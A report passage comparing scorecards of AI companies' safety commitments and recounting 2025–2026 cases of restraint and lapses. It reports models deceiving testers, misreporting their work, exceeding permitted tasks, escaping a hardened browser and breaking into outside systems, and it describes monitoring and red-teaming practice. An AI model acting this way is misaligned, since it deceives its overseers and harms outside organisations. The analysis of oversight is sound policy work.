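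Of the eight commitments, red-teaming and the security of model weights bear most directly on dual-use capabilities, and each has three indicators worth one point apiece. The red-teaming indicators are internal tests, tests by outsiders, and coverage of every subject on the White House list. The security indicators are a secure environment, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights.

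| Company | Red-teaming, out of 3 | Weight security, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | 3 | 2 |
| Google | 2 | 1 |
| Meta, Nvidia | 2 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 2 |
| Amazon | 1 | 1 |
| Cohere, Scale AI, Stability AI | 1 | 0 |
| Palantir | 0 | 0 or 3 |
| Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Salesforce | 0 | 0 |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for covering the whole list. That indicator is very strict because the list includes risks as varied as biological weapons, bias and self-replication. A company that had tested exhaustively for biology and hacking but never for self-replication would get the same zero as one that had tested for nothing. The study therefore can't show how many companies tested for biology and hacking, the two dangers that most of the codes' drafters worried about.

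Weight security scored worst, with an average of 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results section. The whole difference comes from three cells out of 480, all for Palantir, which gets no points in the abstract's average and full marks in the detailed table. On either count, at least ten companies had published nothing that earned a point. Meta's zero is hard to interpret, because it was then giving away the weights of its best-known models.

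The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many companies got full marks there because they don't make models that generate either. The eight companies that do averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues also doubt that it is sensible to ask companies that largely don't develop models to secure model weights. An overall score combines these cases with real successes and failures, so the scores for individual commitments are more informative.

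### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues, of the safety organisation SaferAI, set a much higher standard. They compared the twelve published frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Their 65 criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (with safeguards and security), and governing the process. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A bare mention gets 10%, a partial answer 25%, and a thorough one 75% or more. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

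Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI had 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. Advice from the people who later grade a framework is an obvious advantage, though G42's third place may be deserved.

One scoring criterion, for example, is whether a company has defined, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area it covers. Describing a scenario is enough.

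- Meta scored 75%, because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud.
- xAI scored 50%. It names a figure for misuse, more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but sets no limit for loss of control.
- Google DeepMind scored 10%, because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms.

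The criterion makes up a third of a subgroup, which is worth 80% of a larger one, which is worth 35% of the risk-analysis group, which is a quarter of the total. Its share of the overall score is therefore

1/3 × 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.023.

Full marks on this item add 2.3 points to a score out of 100. Meta's 75% adds about 1.7 points and Google DeepMind's 10% adds about 0.2, so this item alone gives Meta a lead of 1.5 points, more than its overall lead of about one point. If the reviewers had read Meta's list of outcomes as things to avoid rather than as a limit on acceptable risk, Google DeepMind would probably have scored higher than Meta overall.

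A related criterion also calls for a probability, such as a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. No company came close to meeting it. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. Companies can fairly answer that nobody knows how to estimate these probabilities for AI. But the rubric gives no credit for admitting this, and a company could raise its score by publishing a number it could not check.

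The scores for security and safeguards are more informative about dual-use capabilities than the overall scores. Scores for protecting model weights ran from 0% for xAI and Naver to 74% for Amazon, whose framework devotes nearly three pages to the subject and names its encryption standards. No company scored above 40% for safeguards against misuse. No framework contains a measurable target for these safeguards, such as a maximum share of attempts that get past the filters, or a commitment to let outside testers write up their findings without interference.

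### Could one company score 54%?

Stelling and colleagues also combined the highest scores that any company achieved on each criterion. A hypothetical company with all of these scores would get 54% overall, three times the median. They infer that much stronger frameworks are feasible now, since each part of the hypothetical company's framework already exists in a real one.

| Group of criteria | Median | Best practices combined |
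|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Identification | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, probably because risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors are long established and a company can copy them from a bank. There is less to copy for the analysis, because nobody has yet worked out how to do it well. G42 has a management risk committee, OpenAI's and Naver's frameworks give their boards a say over risk decisions, and Anthropic has an official responsible for its policy, but no company has all of these.

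The 54% probably somewhat overestimates what is feasible. Judgments on single criteria contain errors, and taking the best of twelve scores on each of the 65 criteria also selects errors in the companies' favour. Some of the promises may also have been easy to make. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five leading developers, and a company whose models are far from dangerous gives up little by promising to stop if one becomes dangerous. Stelling and colleagues also raise this possibility. Even if the combined score were ten points lower, it would still be well above twice the median.

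### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies more broadly. For its July 2026 index, seven researchers and governance experts, including Stuart Russell, reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence includes published documents, benchmark results and a survey that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Each reviewer gives every company a grade from A to F in each area and decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the grades and keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

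Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Risk assessment, the area closest to this report's subject, covers tests for dangerous capabilities, trials of how much a model helps people, and testing by outsiders before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+ in this area, with OpenAI slightly ahead because it ran a broader range of tests. Meta got a D+, xAI got a D-, and the other four failed.

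The index covers matters that the two academic studies omit, such as lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, military contracts and lobbying. It is therefore a better guide than the studies to a company's general character, but a worse guide to its compliance with any code. The institute also judges companies by its own view of good conduct. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised.

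### Reports to the OECD

In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a system for companies to report on themselves under the G7's Hiroshima code. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies. Meta and xAI did not take part.

The questions about identifying risks and testing systems are open-ended, so a company can write that it tests for biological weapons and hacking without giving a threshold or a result. A firm that builds on other companies' models may have no such tests to describe. The OECD publishes the reports but doesn't grade or verify them. They are useful mainly because everyone answers the same questions, which makes an evasive answer easier to spot. The Future of Life Institute counts taking part in the reporting as one of its 37 indicators.

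### Disclosure and conduct

A company earns a point in the White House study only if it did something, published an account of it, and the researchers found the account. Suppose that 80% of companies protect their model weights well but only a quarter of those describe how. The average score would be

0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20,

or 20%. It would also be 20% if only a fifth of companies protected their weights and all of them wrote about it. The real average was 17% or 23%, which fits either story, although the first describes a fairly safe industry and the second an alarming one.

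This problem is worst for security, since a detailed account of a company's defences also helps thieves. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness would be a mistake, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could presumably disclose more without serious harm. This argument works for general statements, such as whether a company has an insider-threat programme, but is weaker for the details an outsider would need to judge the programme's quality.

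Biology has a similar problem. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Anthropic kept a list of specific weapons-related capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, but shared it only with selected bodies such as government safety institutes. A reader scoring the public framework sees a vague threshold and marks it down, though Anthropic's staff may have had a precise one. Nobody outside Anthropic and those bodies can tell whether the list was strict.

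Scores that overstate a company's safety practices are just as easy to find. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card (the usual summary of a model's tests and limits). Stelling and colleagues mention this case as a limitation of their method. They also rate xAI's five-step account of how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon as the best published example of its kind. That account helped xAI get an above-average score for identifying risks, but the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team.

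Scores also go out of date. The 34% that Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's policy was for version 2.2, and by November 2026 METR listed five later versions.

### How the rubric changes the ranking

| Company | White House study | Framework study | AI Safety Index, overall | AI Safety Index, frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ | B- |
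| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | Never signed | 16% | F | D |

OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% are compatible because they measure different things. The first is the share of some fairly undemanding promises for which OpenAI had published evidence, and the second rates its framework against what one might expect of a nuclear operator. Either score reported alone would give a very different impression of OpenAI from the other.

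The same evidence can produce different rankings depending on how the scores are averaged. In the White House study, Google scores higher than Microsoft, 77% to 73%, if all 30 indicators count equally. If the eight commitments count equally, Microsoft scores higher, 74% to 72%. The commitment on public reporting has seven indicators and Google did well on it, while the commitment on rewarding people who report flaws has only two, and Microsoft met both. Neither method is wrong, but both give red-teaming too little weight if it matters more than public education about AI.

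Scores also depend on which documents are assessed. Google DeepMind ranks above Meta in the AI Safety Index and in AI Lab Watch, another public scorecard, where it scored 20% to Meta's 5%. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead because they read only the frameworks, and Meta's has firmer wording and more explicit threat scenarios. Google DeepMind publishes much more safety research, but their method gives no credit for it. Such research seems more relevant than a framework's wording for predicting how a company will behave, although the wording is what counts when holding the company to a promise.

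On weight security, Amazon scores highest by a wide margin in the framework study but earned only one point of three in the White House study, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. This is partly because Amazon's framework appeared after the White House study stopped collecting evidence. A company's rank on security can therefore change within months even if its actual security stays the same.

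The two academic studies include a score for every company on every item, with reasons, so readers who disagree with the weights can change them. That isn't possible with the AI Safety Index, because each reviewer weights the evidence at their own discretion and the individual grades are confidential. A company that gets a D therefore can't find out which judgment kept it from getting a C, although experts may well combine the evidence more sensibly than a formula does.

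### What companies reply

Companies have mostly responded by publishing their own accounts of how they keep their promises, as eight of the sixteen White House signatories had done. Wang and colleagues disagreed with some of these. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information with companies and governments by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limits. The researchers credited this as public reporting instead, because they read the promise as covering information that isn't already public. This is a reasonable dispute about what the text means. Salesforce pointed to its rewards for people who find security flaws but earned no point because it didn't say whether the scheme covered its AI systems, which it could easily clarify on its website.

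Anthropic has a page that lists each of its commitments and what it says it has done to meet them. Wang and colleagues recommend the page as a model for others. It doesn't prove that Anthropic did these things, but it saves critics weeks of searching and lets them see any gaps.

Other companies give reasons for the risks they leave out. Cohere excludes radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replication from its framework because it considers the research on them immature, often without clear theories of how harm would occur. This is better than giving no explanation, as most companies do for the risks they exclude. But a company could run rough tests in the meantime, even if the state of the research limits its confidence in the results.

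The Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. That may be true, but it also gives outsiders a reason to trust the promises less. If a company will relax its safeguards when a rival does, its framework describes what it will do only as long as the rival keeps its own safeguards in place.

A more general defence is that frameworks are working documents, meant to help a company learn, and that rigid promises would lock in early mistakes. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks suit internal learning much better than public accountability, but leave open which purpose they should serve. SB 53 and the EU Code partly settle that question for the largest developers by giving their frameworks legal weight. Those companies can hardly present a framework to regulators as a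 legal safeguard and then tell critics it is only a working document.

### Where the scorers agree

All three scoring projects ranked Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two, although the best marks in the framework study and the AI Safety Index were only 34% and a C+. All three also found gaps in outside checks. In the White House study, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. In the framework study, Stelling and colleagues found that only G42 and Anthropic firmly committed to regular outside reviews of how they follow their frameworks, and Anthropic's commitment covered whether it followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also criticized missing audits, thresholds without numbers, and uncertainty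 about who inside a company can stop a release.

These scores agree, but they are not fully independent. The scorers read many of the same documents, and the institute's four indicators for safety frameworks have the same names as the four groups of criteria in the SaferAI study. If published frameworks misrepresent what companies do, all the scorers could be making the same mistake.

Conclusions about the codes themselves are more reliable, because anyone can read their texts. The White House commitments did not specify what would count as keeping them, so Wang and colleagues had to write a test for each one, and they debated a quarter of the results among themselves. They recommend that future codes state their goals precisely, fit each promise to the companies that make it, and require a public report, for example six months after signing. For the companies that signed the White House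 Accord, a report on that schedule would be due at the end of March 2027, two months after their own target for a first board review.

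## What companies did when a commitment became costly

Publishing a safety framework is easy for a company, but keeping to it can mean delaying a product, using computing power for monitoring, or letting a rival launch first. Several commitments came under this pressure between late 2024 and late 2026, most visibly at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. When a company holds back a model, it is hard to tell whether its code was the reason, because the company may have been concerned about customers or legal risk and might have done the same without a code.

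### The 2023 pledges after the election

The White House commitments of 2023 were to last until regulation on the same issues took effect, so Donald Trump's election in November 2024 did not end them. But the officials who had brokered them were leaving, and Trump had vowed to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. For its article *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories that month whether they would keep their pledges.

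Inflection AI and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce answered in general terms. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to posts by its chief executive, Sam Altman, congratulating Trump, and IBM argued against mandatory outside audits. The article has no answer from the other seven companies, including Google and Meta.

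After the election, only three of sixteen companies reaffirmed their pledges, though a company that declined to comment had not necessarily broken its promises. Wang and colleagues found that by the end of that year Anthropic had published evidence of keeping most of its pledges. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute told FedScoop that the pledges were broad and not "game-changing", and the article noted that companies were likely to work on many of the same issues anyway. If so, keeping the pledges required little change, and the companies' conduct after the election is weak evidence of the code's effect. Still, reaffirming the pledges would have taken one sentence, and the other companies apparently preferred not to commit themselves until they knew what the new administration wanted.

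### Google's late report

Critics were still using the 2023 pledges as a standard in 2025. On 25 March that year, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, free to anyone, without a safety report. It had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, including the results of safety tests. That promise covered only models more powerful than the industry's best, but Google's own marketing put Gemini 2.5 Pro in that group. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) quotes the company's claim that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

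The company explained that the release was "experimental", according to a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. The label might matter to a business customer deciding whether to rely on the model, but someone who wants help writing malware can still use it for free.

Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-April, about a week after an earlier Fortune article. According to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*, a spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". The spokesperson said a fuller technical report would follow with the final version. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, found the card's information on safety tests "meager". A later update mentioned outside testers but didn't name them.

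In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). One of them, the former defence secretary Des Browne, warned of a dangerous race if leading companies treat such commitments as optional. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its Seoul commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute was among those that had tested the model.

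The White House text calls for a report on each significant release but sets no deadline, so Google could argue that it kept its commitment even though its report was three weeks late. That defence is weak because a safety report is most useful before people start relying on the model. The EU Code closes this gap by requiring companies to report to the AI Office before they put a model on the market.

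Google would probably have published a model card even without a code of conduct, because it had usually done so for earlier models. The codes evidently didn't make it publish on time, but they let critics call the late card a broken promise, which seems to have been their main effect here. In their letter, the lawmakers asked for a timetable for future reports, which the original promise should have included.

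### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of the well-known safety frameworks and contained the most demanding promise. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 version as stating that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the commitment as also covering deployment.

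Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The difference is clearest for models that could help an expert team make a new biological weapon far deadlier than COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers couldn't misuse or steal it. For its own models, Anthropic promises to use protections at least as strong as those it already uses against less skilled attackers, to apply them to more kinds of request, and to give governments policy advice.

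Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in the post announcing it. First, tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a long laboratory trial on biological risk gave ambiguous results, by which time more powerful models had appeared. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, one company could not achieve some of the safeguards that the old policy implied. The research organisation RAND, for instance, describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's remark to TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

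The uncertainty about tests doesn't explain much, because Anthropic had faced it before and had applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, which a company can do again. The argument about competitors explains more. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. But that was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. By its own account, it had hoped that governments would be ready to act together by the time models reached the hardest thresholds, and they weren't.

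Critics saw a broken commitment, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. An employee's personal defence, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Each side is partly right. Anthropic didn't train or release a model in breach of the old promise, and it says in its new policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". But if a company withdraws a promise as a situation that would make it hard to keep approaches, the promise gives outsiders no assurance about that situation, even if the company withdraws it openly.

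OpenAI leaves itself less freedom in handling the same problem. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. A similar clause would have addressed much of Anthropic's concern while keeping the default.

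Anthropic says the old policy did change what it built. To meet the policy's standard for chemical and biological weapons, the company developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and turned them on in May 2025. The policy probably sped up this work by making the classifiers a condition of launch, though Anthropic might have built them eventually anyway, since some rivals built similar ones. Version 3.0 keeps the classifiers and adds risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

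The revision also moved some obligations to a separate compliance document, which Anthropic now uses to meet legal requirements such as California's, so a weaker voluntary policy doesn't necessarily mean a weaker enforceable one. METR's *Published company policies* lists later versions of the voluntary policy, including two from April 2026.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced its best model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Anthropic wrote in the system card, a report on the model's tests, that the large increase in capabilities had led it to withhold the model from general release. A limited set of partners would use it for defensive security work instead.

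*Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a forum discussion, quotes the system card as stating that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". One participant took this to mean that the policy had failed to catch a dangerous model. Another took it to mean only that the danger was of a different kind from those the policy addresses. Version 3.0 of the policy partly supports both readings. It worked as written, but its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, and not hacking, which turned out to be the first capability that mattered.

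The White House and Seoul commitments did not require Anthropic's restraint with Mythos either, since both let the company decide whether a hacking ability should stop a release. Mythos is therefore the clearest case of restraint that would have happened without a code. Anthropic had other reasons to be careful, because its customers run the software that such a model can break into, and a major attack using a newly released Claude would have been disastrous for the company's legal position and reputation.

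Even this case includes an alleged lapse. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that Anthropic should have published earlier because partners had the model well before 7 April, as their testimonials in the announcement show. Whether Anthropic broke the rule depends on whether giving a model to selected partners counts as releasing it. If the complaint is correct, the lapse was a delay in publishing, not a dangerous release, but it broke a rule Anthropic had written only weeks before.

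Anthropic withheld models of this class from general users for only two months, which gave defenders a head start and gave the company time to prepare a version it could sell. In June, it released a more capable successor in two forms. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went to a small number of trusted partners.

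### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's case is different because its framework contained a relevant rule. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them from a general instruction. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

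On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of ability in an unreleased model called Astra. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had reached that conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for the latest models meant for release. The largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

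On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), experts had watched the model break out of a hardened web browser and take control of the computer using previously unknown flaws. The company also judged its safeguards now good enough for release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI launched the model two days later to a limited group of organisations, with ordinary customers to follow within days. Only a small group of testers received the most advanced security functions.

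On a strict reading of its commitment, OpenAI should have halted all development of Astra as soon as it suspected the model was Critical, but it continued smaller-scale work under the new controls. OpenAI can argue that the halt applies only until it has specified adequate safeguards, and that it specified them at once for the work it allowed to continue. The wording permits this, although a reader in 2025 would probably have expected something closer to a full stop. In the framework, OpenAI also said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, eleven days after the warning, the company was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

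The company also judged its own safeguards. When it tested attempts to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. Classifiers and account checks are meant to catch the rest. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but sets no numerical threshold, so nobody outside the company could have shown that a refusal rate of 91.5%, or even 80%, would be too low.

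OpenAI warned that the safeguards might slow or stop customers' legitimate work, some of it unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI did not use the provision in its framework that allowed it to relax safeguards. None of its three announcements about Astra cites a rival's weaker safeguards as a reason to do so.

OpenAI would probably have slowed down somewhat even without the framework, since its models had attacked Hugging Face in July and part of the August pause was a direct response to that. But the framework seems to have affected how the company slowed down. It defined in advance what counted as Critical, so staff had to decide by a certain point whether a model met that definition, and it made a public announcement hard to avoid once they concluded that one might. A company with no written threshold could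 have called the same test results impressive and carried on.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always report accurately what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission for. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The announcement came a day before the company's annual developer conference.

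Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* described the decision as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November that it was still holding the model back, and accepted that its safety requirements slow releases.

The framework requires protection against misaligned behaviour, meaning harmful actions the model takes on its own, before OpenAI releases any model at the Critical level. GPT-6.1 Astra presumably reached that level, as its predecessor had, so the decision fits the framework. But Jain described a trade-off and a bar, and didn't name a threshold. OpenAI could also have made the same decision for ordinary commercial reasons, because banks and hospitals would soon complain about an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then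 misreports what it did. The case is therefore weaker evidence for codes than Astra's, even though the restraint lasted longer.

OpenAI signed the White House Accord a day after the decision, so the accord, which commits the company to check that its models behave as intended, cannot have required it. The negotiations may have had some influence, but there is no conclusive public evidence either way.

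### Testing and internal use

Jain also said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar when it releases a model to users. This leaves open what bar applies before release. During 2026, models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems, and most of the codes then in force contained little about such events.

| Text | Testing | Use inside the company |
|---|---|---|
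| White House, 2023 | Promises tests before major public releases, with no rules for running them safely | Not covered, apart from the security of weights |
| G7, 2023 | Should take place in secure environments | Not named |
| Seoul, 2024 | The promise to stop covers development, at thresholds each company sets | Not named |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Safeguards during development at the Critical level; security controls at the High level below it | Covers significant new agents; at the High level for hacking, large-scale use requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour |
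| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | No separate threshold for hacking | Risk reports cover internal models that pose significant extra risk |

A good test of a model's dangerous capabilities is riskier than ordinary use. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, because that is closest to what a determined attacker could achieve. The company therefore removes several protections when it knows least about what the model can do, and has to rely on an isolated test environment to make up for all of them.

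OpenAI's framework came closest to covering this, but the company had not monitored every training run or other use in which models had access to tools. It had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest. After July it required monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning with tools, for any model at least as capable as its previous flagship. OpenAI aims for the system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious, and staff should stop the work if they can't rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes. A shared code could adopt concrete terms like these. The 2026 Accord covers training but sets no such time limits.

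### What restrained them

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work while Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies had signed the White House and Seoul commitments, so the text of those commitments does not explain why they acted differently.

In explaining their decisions, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic cited the Seoul commitments or the White House pledges. OpenAI's three posts on Astra refer repeatedly to its own Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's post on version 3.0 of its policy omits the Seoul commitments even though they include a promise to stop that resembles the one it was dropping. Both companies had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the summit could not have prompted them. Anthropic believes its policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to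 adopt similar ones within months. If so, imitation of rivals influenced the leading companies more than any summit did, while the Seoul deadline mattered more for the companies that followed.

However, a company's own policy is no longer purely voluntary. Under California's SB 53, OpenAI had a legal reason to follow its framework in August 2026 that Google didn't have when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three cases of restraint came after the law took effect. With so few cases, this could easily be chance, and more capable models also arrived in 2026, but the timing is a reason not to attribute the restraint entirely to the voluntary framework.

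Investors and customers give companies reasons both to keep a commitment and to break it. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which made a long delay expensive and a catastrophe even more expensive. Companies can also sell restricted access. On 5 November, two months after limiting Astra's security functions, OpenAI introduced a separate product called GPT-6 Cyber. Selling a dangerous ability to vetted defenders may be the safest way to use it, but it means restricting the ability costs a company less than it seems to.

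The delays so far have been short. The longest was for GPT-6.1 Astra, which launched 27 days after the first warning. A further pause in September, covering training and tests of OpenAI's most capable models, lasted 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. These decisions show that companies will accept delays of weeks, at real expense, when their own tests alarm them. They don't show what a company would do if its framework required a year-long halt while a rival kept selling.

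### A biased sample

The public record of what companies did when a commitment became hard to keep is incomplete and biased. Companies have good reason to announce that they delayed a model for safety, especially if waiting customers would notice the delay anyway, and good reason to keep quiet about skipping a test. Reporters look for broken promises and are unlikely to cover a framework that worked as planned and delayed a minor release by two days.

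These biases can produce almost any picture. Let k be the share of costly promises that companies keep, a the chance that a kept promise becomes public, and b the chance that a broken one does. The share of kept promises among the public cases is then

ka / (ka + (1 − k)b).

Suppose that companies keep half their costly promises. If 60% of the kept promises and 20% of the broken ones become public, three quarters of the known cases will show restraint. If those percentages are reversed, only a quarter will. Nobody knows the actual percentages for AI companies, so we can't infer how often they keep costly promises from three cases of restraint and three of weakness, silence or lateness.

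The sample is also narrow, since all the examples of restraint come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish more than most of their rivals. When OpenAI slowed Astra, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over its hacking abilities. Companies whose frameworks contain no thresholds cannot be seen crossing one. The sample also omits promises that companies decided not to make because they foresaw the burden.

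Codes could reduce the bias by requiring companies to record every decision made at a threshold, including decisions to go ahead. Each entry would give the date, the test result, the safeguard applied and the length of any delay. Where publishing the full version was unsafe, an outside body would hold it. OpenAI voluntarily published most of this information for Astra. If companies had to report their launches too, it would be easy to spot one that reported only its pauses.

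## What studies of voluntary codes in other industries found

AI companies have had voluntary codes for little more than three years, too short a time to compare harm done by members with harm done by non-members. The chemical industry has had one since the late 1980s, and US law has required large plants to report their toxic emissions every year since 1987, so researchers can check whether members pollute less. Nuclear power and DNA synthesis also have voluntary bodies. There is less data on them, but they aim to prevent rare disasters, which are closer to the harms the AI codes address.

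A simple comparison of members with non-members can mislead, because companies choose whether to join. According to Jennifer Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes in industries that the public and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe. Within such an industry, the firms with the worst records may have the most to gain from a better reputation. If they join, members will look bad even if the code helps them, whereas a code that does nothing will seem to work if mostly conscientious firms join. The better studies try to correct for this, and much of their disagreement is about how.

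### Responsible Care

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%, and people who lived more than a few miles from a plant mostly didn't distinguish one company from another. The industry's main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

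The code has ten principles and, in its original form, more than a hundred management practices. These set out what a company should do without setting targets for the results. For example, a company had to have a programme for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but could choose how much to reduce them. As King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), it could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress, and the chief executive signed the form. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so.

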